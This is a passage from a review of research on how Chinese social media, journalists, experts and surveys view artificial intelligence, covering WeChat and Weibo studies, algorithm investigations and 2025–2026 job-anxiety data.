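Mao and Shi-Kupfer looked specifically for critical discussion of AI, whereas Zeng, Chan and Schäfer studied AI coverage as a whole. They searched WeChat public accounts for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020 and found 1,173 posts. After they removed duplicates, promotions for events and books, and purely factual news reports, 395 opinion articles remained. They also searched Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology professionals and students, and kept three answers to each of 124 questions, for a total of 372 posts.

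They then coded by hand how each author judged AI:

| Assessment of AI | WeChat (%) | Zhihu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses risks | 27.1 | 38.7 |
| Neutral, with both risks and benefits | 37.7 | 35.5 |
| Beneficial | 7.1 | 19.4 |
| No assessment | 28.1 | 6.5 |

WeChat authors took sides less often than Zhihu authors. Many were academics who went straight to discussing a philosophical problem, and others called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on its users. But among the WeChat articles that took a side, those stressing risks outnumbered favourable ones by almost four to one, compared with two to one on Zhihu. On this subject, the researchers and companies that dominate WeChat were no more enthusiastic than the general public, who wrote most of the Zhihu posts.

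The two groups worried about different things. On WeChat, the most common concerns were who is responsible when AI fails (18.1 per cent of concerns), privacy (16.5 per cent) and bias or discrimination (16.1 per cent). Jobs accounted for only 8 per cent. On Zhihu, jobs came second with 11.7 per cent, while privacy accounted for 2.9 per cent.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer's figure of 9.1 per cent for "concerns for humanity" on Zhihu, such as the fear that AI will overtake people or erode human relationships, is probably a misprint. Jobs ranked second on Zhihu at 11.7 per cent, yet the text gives no higher figure. The eight percentages in the text also add up to only about 54, compared with about 91 on WeChat. Since their summary describes the future of humanity as a main worry on Zhihu, concerns for humanity were probably the most common there, with a share well above 9.1 per cent. The WeChat figure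 for the same category, 10.3 per cent, raises no such problem.

None of this refutes the finding that AI coverage on WeChat contained little critical debate. Mao and Shi-Kupfer chose search terms that critics tend to use, and they discarded the promotions and plain news that fill much of ordinary coverage. Their percentages describe only what authors write when they discuss AI ethics, so they can't show how many authors discuss it. Suppose WeChat accounts had published 100,000 articles on AI, including 1,000 opinion pieces on ethics. If 27.1 per cent of the opinion pieces stressed risks, those 271 pieces would make up about 0.3 per cent of all the articles. A debate of that size could be lively and still be too small to form its own topic in a model of all the articles.

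Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite the earlier finding without disputing it. But they had no comparable sample from People's Daily, so their results don't show whether WeChat articles on AI ethics were more critical than official ones.

### Companies as targets, the state as protector

Critical journalism about AI has also appeared on WeChat. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024) analyses 23 investigations by Chinese journalists that public accounts carried between January 2019 and May 2023. The researchers searched through Sogou for "algorithm" and "AI" and got more than 45,000 results. They picked 11 investigations from the first 30 pages and found another 12 through the accounts that had published those 11. This method is good for finding prominent articles, but it can't show how common such reporting is.

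Nearly all the investigations were critical, and most described life under algorithms in bleak terms. The best known, "Delivery workers, trapped in the system", appeared in the magazine *People* in 2020. Its author traced traffic accidents involving food couriers to software that kept speeding up their work. The article caused public outrage, and two major delivery platforms promised changes. In another investigation, a reporter ordered rides on different phones and found that the Didi app quoted iPhone users a higher price in 5 of 12 tests, though the difference was often half a yuan or less.

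Journalists scrutinised private companies but barely examined the government's uses of AI, and tended to present the state as the protector. One article, for example, praised new rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and reported that popular apps had since added buttons to switch off personalised content. Ji and colleagues found no similar scrutiny of how the state made its policies or what harm these might do. They note that German journalists had also questioned their own state's role.

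The WeChat articles that Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied show much the same pattern. Authors who wrote about bias mostly took their examples from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software. The only Chinese examples of discrimination concerned commercial platforms that charged customers different prices. The remedy authors recommended most often was for the state to set laws and standards (31.2 per cent of recommendations).

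Ji and colleagues think that the journalists contributed to a counter-public sphere, but this is only partly convincing. The couriers fit the theory well, since they had little say in how companies or officials talked about AI, and the investigation let them be heard. But readers could demand tighter control of delivery platforms without disagreeing with the government, which wanted AI laws too. Neither sample contains much that opposes the official AI narrative, for instance by arguing that the police should not use facial recognition or that the state should stop pushing AI into workplaces.

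### Comments and posts after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let many people try AI for themselves. *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024), a Tsinghua University study, compares 40,618 comments posted on Chinese social platforms before the release with 73,775 posted afterwards. To interpret the comments, the researchers combined LDA, an automated method for finding topics, with coding by hand.

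The researchers found that ChatGPT amplified both enthusiasm and fear, and drew attention to competition between countries, a theme of the official plan. Many comments contradicted one another or made only grand, abstract statements, and the researchers doubted that such a discussion could give policymakers practical guidance. Their results suggest that public feeling had grown stronger in both directions, rather than turned against AI. However, comments are readers' reactions, whereas Zeng and colleagues analysed finished articles, so the contrast with the uniformly positive coverage of 2015 to 2018 may be due as much to the kind of text as to the passage of time.

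Zhang's study comes closer to the original comparison because it separates institutions from ordinary users. In 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, institutions mainly promoted compliance with the rules. Ordinary users expressed outrage and anxiety, wrote satire, and argued about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a creative work. A campaign against cheating with AI drew 2.3 billion views, and Zhang believes it contributed to national reforms of academic integrity in 2024.

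Zhang also reports that posts about existential dangers or injustice received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with policy. This difference may partly reflect who wrote the posts, rather than an appetite for criticism. Weibo gives gold badges to influential individuals and blue badges to organisations. Accounts with gold badges averaged 117.95 likes per post, which is also 7.3 times the average of 16.09 for accounts with blue badges. If Zhang derived the comparison from these averages, it may mainly show that well-known people get more likes than institutions.

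Even so, Zhang's study is the best evidence for the kind of disagreement that Zeng, Chan and Schäfer had expected to find. Users developed their own complaints while institutions were promoting something else. But this happened on Weibo, where researchers had found open debates a decade earlier, and the subject attracts critics. Officials also apparently agreed that students should not cheat with AI.

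### What experts say in interviews

Zeng has since helped to compare how experts in China, the United States and Germany imagine the future of AI. Richter's dissertation *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), which includes the comparison, defines "AI imaginaries" as the dominant visions of desirable or undesirable futures for AI. An imaginary is broader than a frame because it concerns a whole future that people want to bring about or prevent.

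The 40 interviews showed a shared idea of an international AI race, and economic success mattered in all three countries. Together with the German and British news coverage, this makes the economic emphasis on WeChat seem less specific to China.

The Chinese experts, who spoke anonymously, were more critical than the WeChat coverage. They complained that the technology sector chases trends and quick returns, and one thought that the government's model of support was often unfriendly to the small teams that produce real breakthroughs. They mostly criticized how China was pursuing AI leadership and did not reject the goal itself. Chinese journalists were willing to advise the researchers but declined formal interviews, even with anonymity.

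### Optimism and job fears in 2025 and 2026

In recent surveys, the Chinese public appears very optimistic about AI. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a joint study with the University of Melbourne, reports that 68 per cent of respondents in China were willing to trust AI and only 10 per cent believed that its risks outweighed its benefits. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 77 per cent in China expected greater use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 65 per cent in India. Most respondents evidently believe in the economic promise that dominated both WeChat and People's Daily Online.

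Some other published figures are less independent than they appear. The magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University for the finding that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits its Chinese data for 2025 to Ipsos, so this is another Ipsos result. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a figure of 69 per cent without naming the survey. The agency suggests that the optimism may come from practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

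Asterisk offers a darker explanation for the optimism in polls. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that they had to seize every new trend or be left behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who signs up for such a course out of fear may still tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and if the only other choice is that it has more drawbacks, the poll will count that person as an optimist.

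A survey by Tencent and Fudan University supports this explanation. As 刘 (2026) reports in *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take away jobs?"), 62 per cent of respondents feared that people who understand AI better would replace them. They worried about this more than about AI itself replacing them.

People's Daily has published evidence of anxiety too. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, the Party's newspaper reported in 2025 that 71.59 per cent of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", second only to the costs of housing and living. The item combines two concerns, so it would also count respondents who worried about finding a good job but not about AI. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has also published figures on public worry. Its research institute asked more than 3,000 internet users more directly about skills,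 and nearly 80 per cent feared that AI would devalue theirs.

Young Americans may worry even more than young Chinese. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes the difference first to the two countries' economic outlooks and job prospects. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72 per cent of China's workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47 per cent in the United States, so fewer Chinese workers have reason to see current AI tools as a threat. This would also help explain why graduates can be very anxious in a largely optimistic country.

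Officials have begun to share the concern about jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks. They placed jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but policy documents show a similar shift. A government framework of September 2025 warned of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour, while the previous year's version mentioned only a change in "traditional views on employment".

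Several people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan that a dispute in Wuhan had contributed to this change. In June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and robotaxis became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the robotaxi service by booking cars and cancelling at the last minute, but found no trace of this online. It may have been a rumour, but if it did happen, the lack of posts about it would fit King, Pan and Roberts's finding that censors concentrate on collective action. In either case, people on social media seem to have influenced the government here rather than repeated its views.

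State media then tried to calm people. In March 2026 *People's Daily* ran a commentary on why AI is not taking people's livelihoods, and *Science and Technology Daily* told online platforms to stop playing up the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. Xinhua backed a Beijing arbitration ruling that a company may not dismiss workers merely because AI can do their jobs, which again presents the state as protecting people from business. This is the "public opinion guidance" that the 2017 plan called for, but it has also made job fears more prominent in the official AI narrative.
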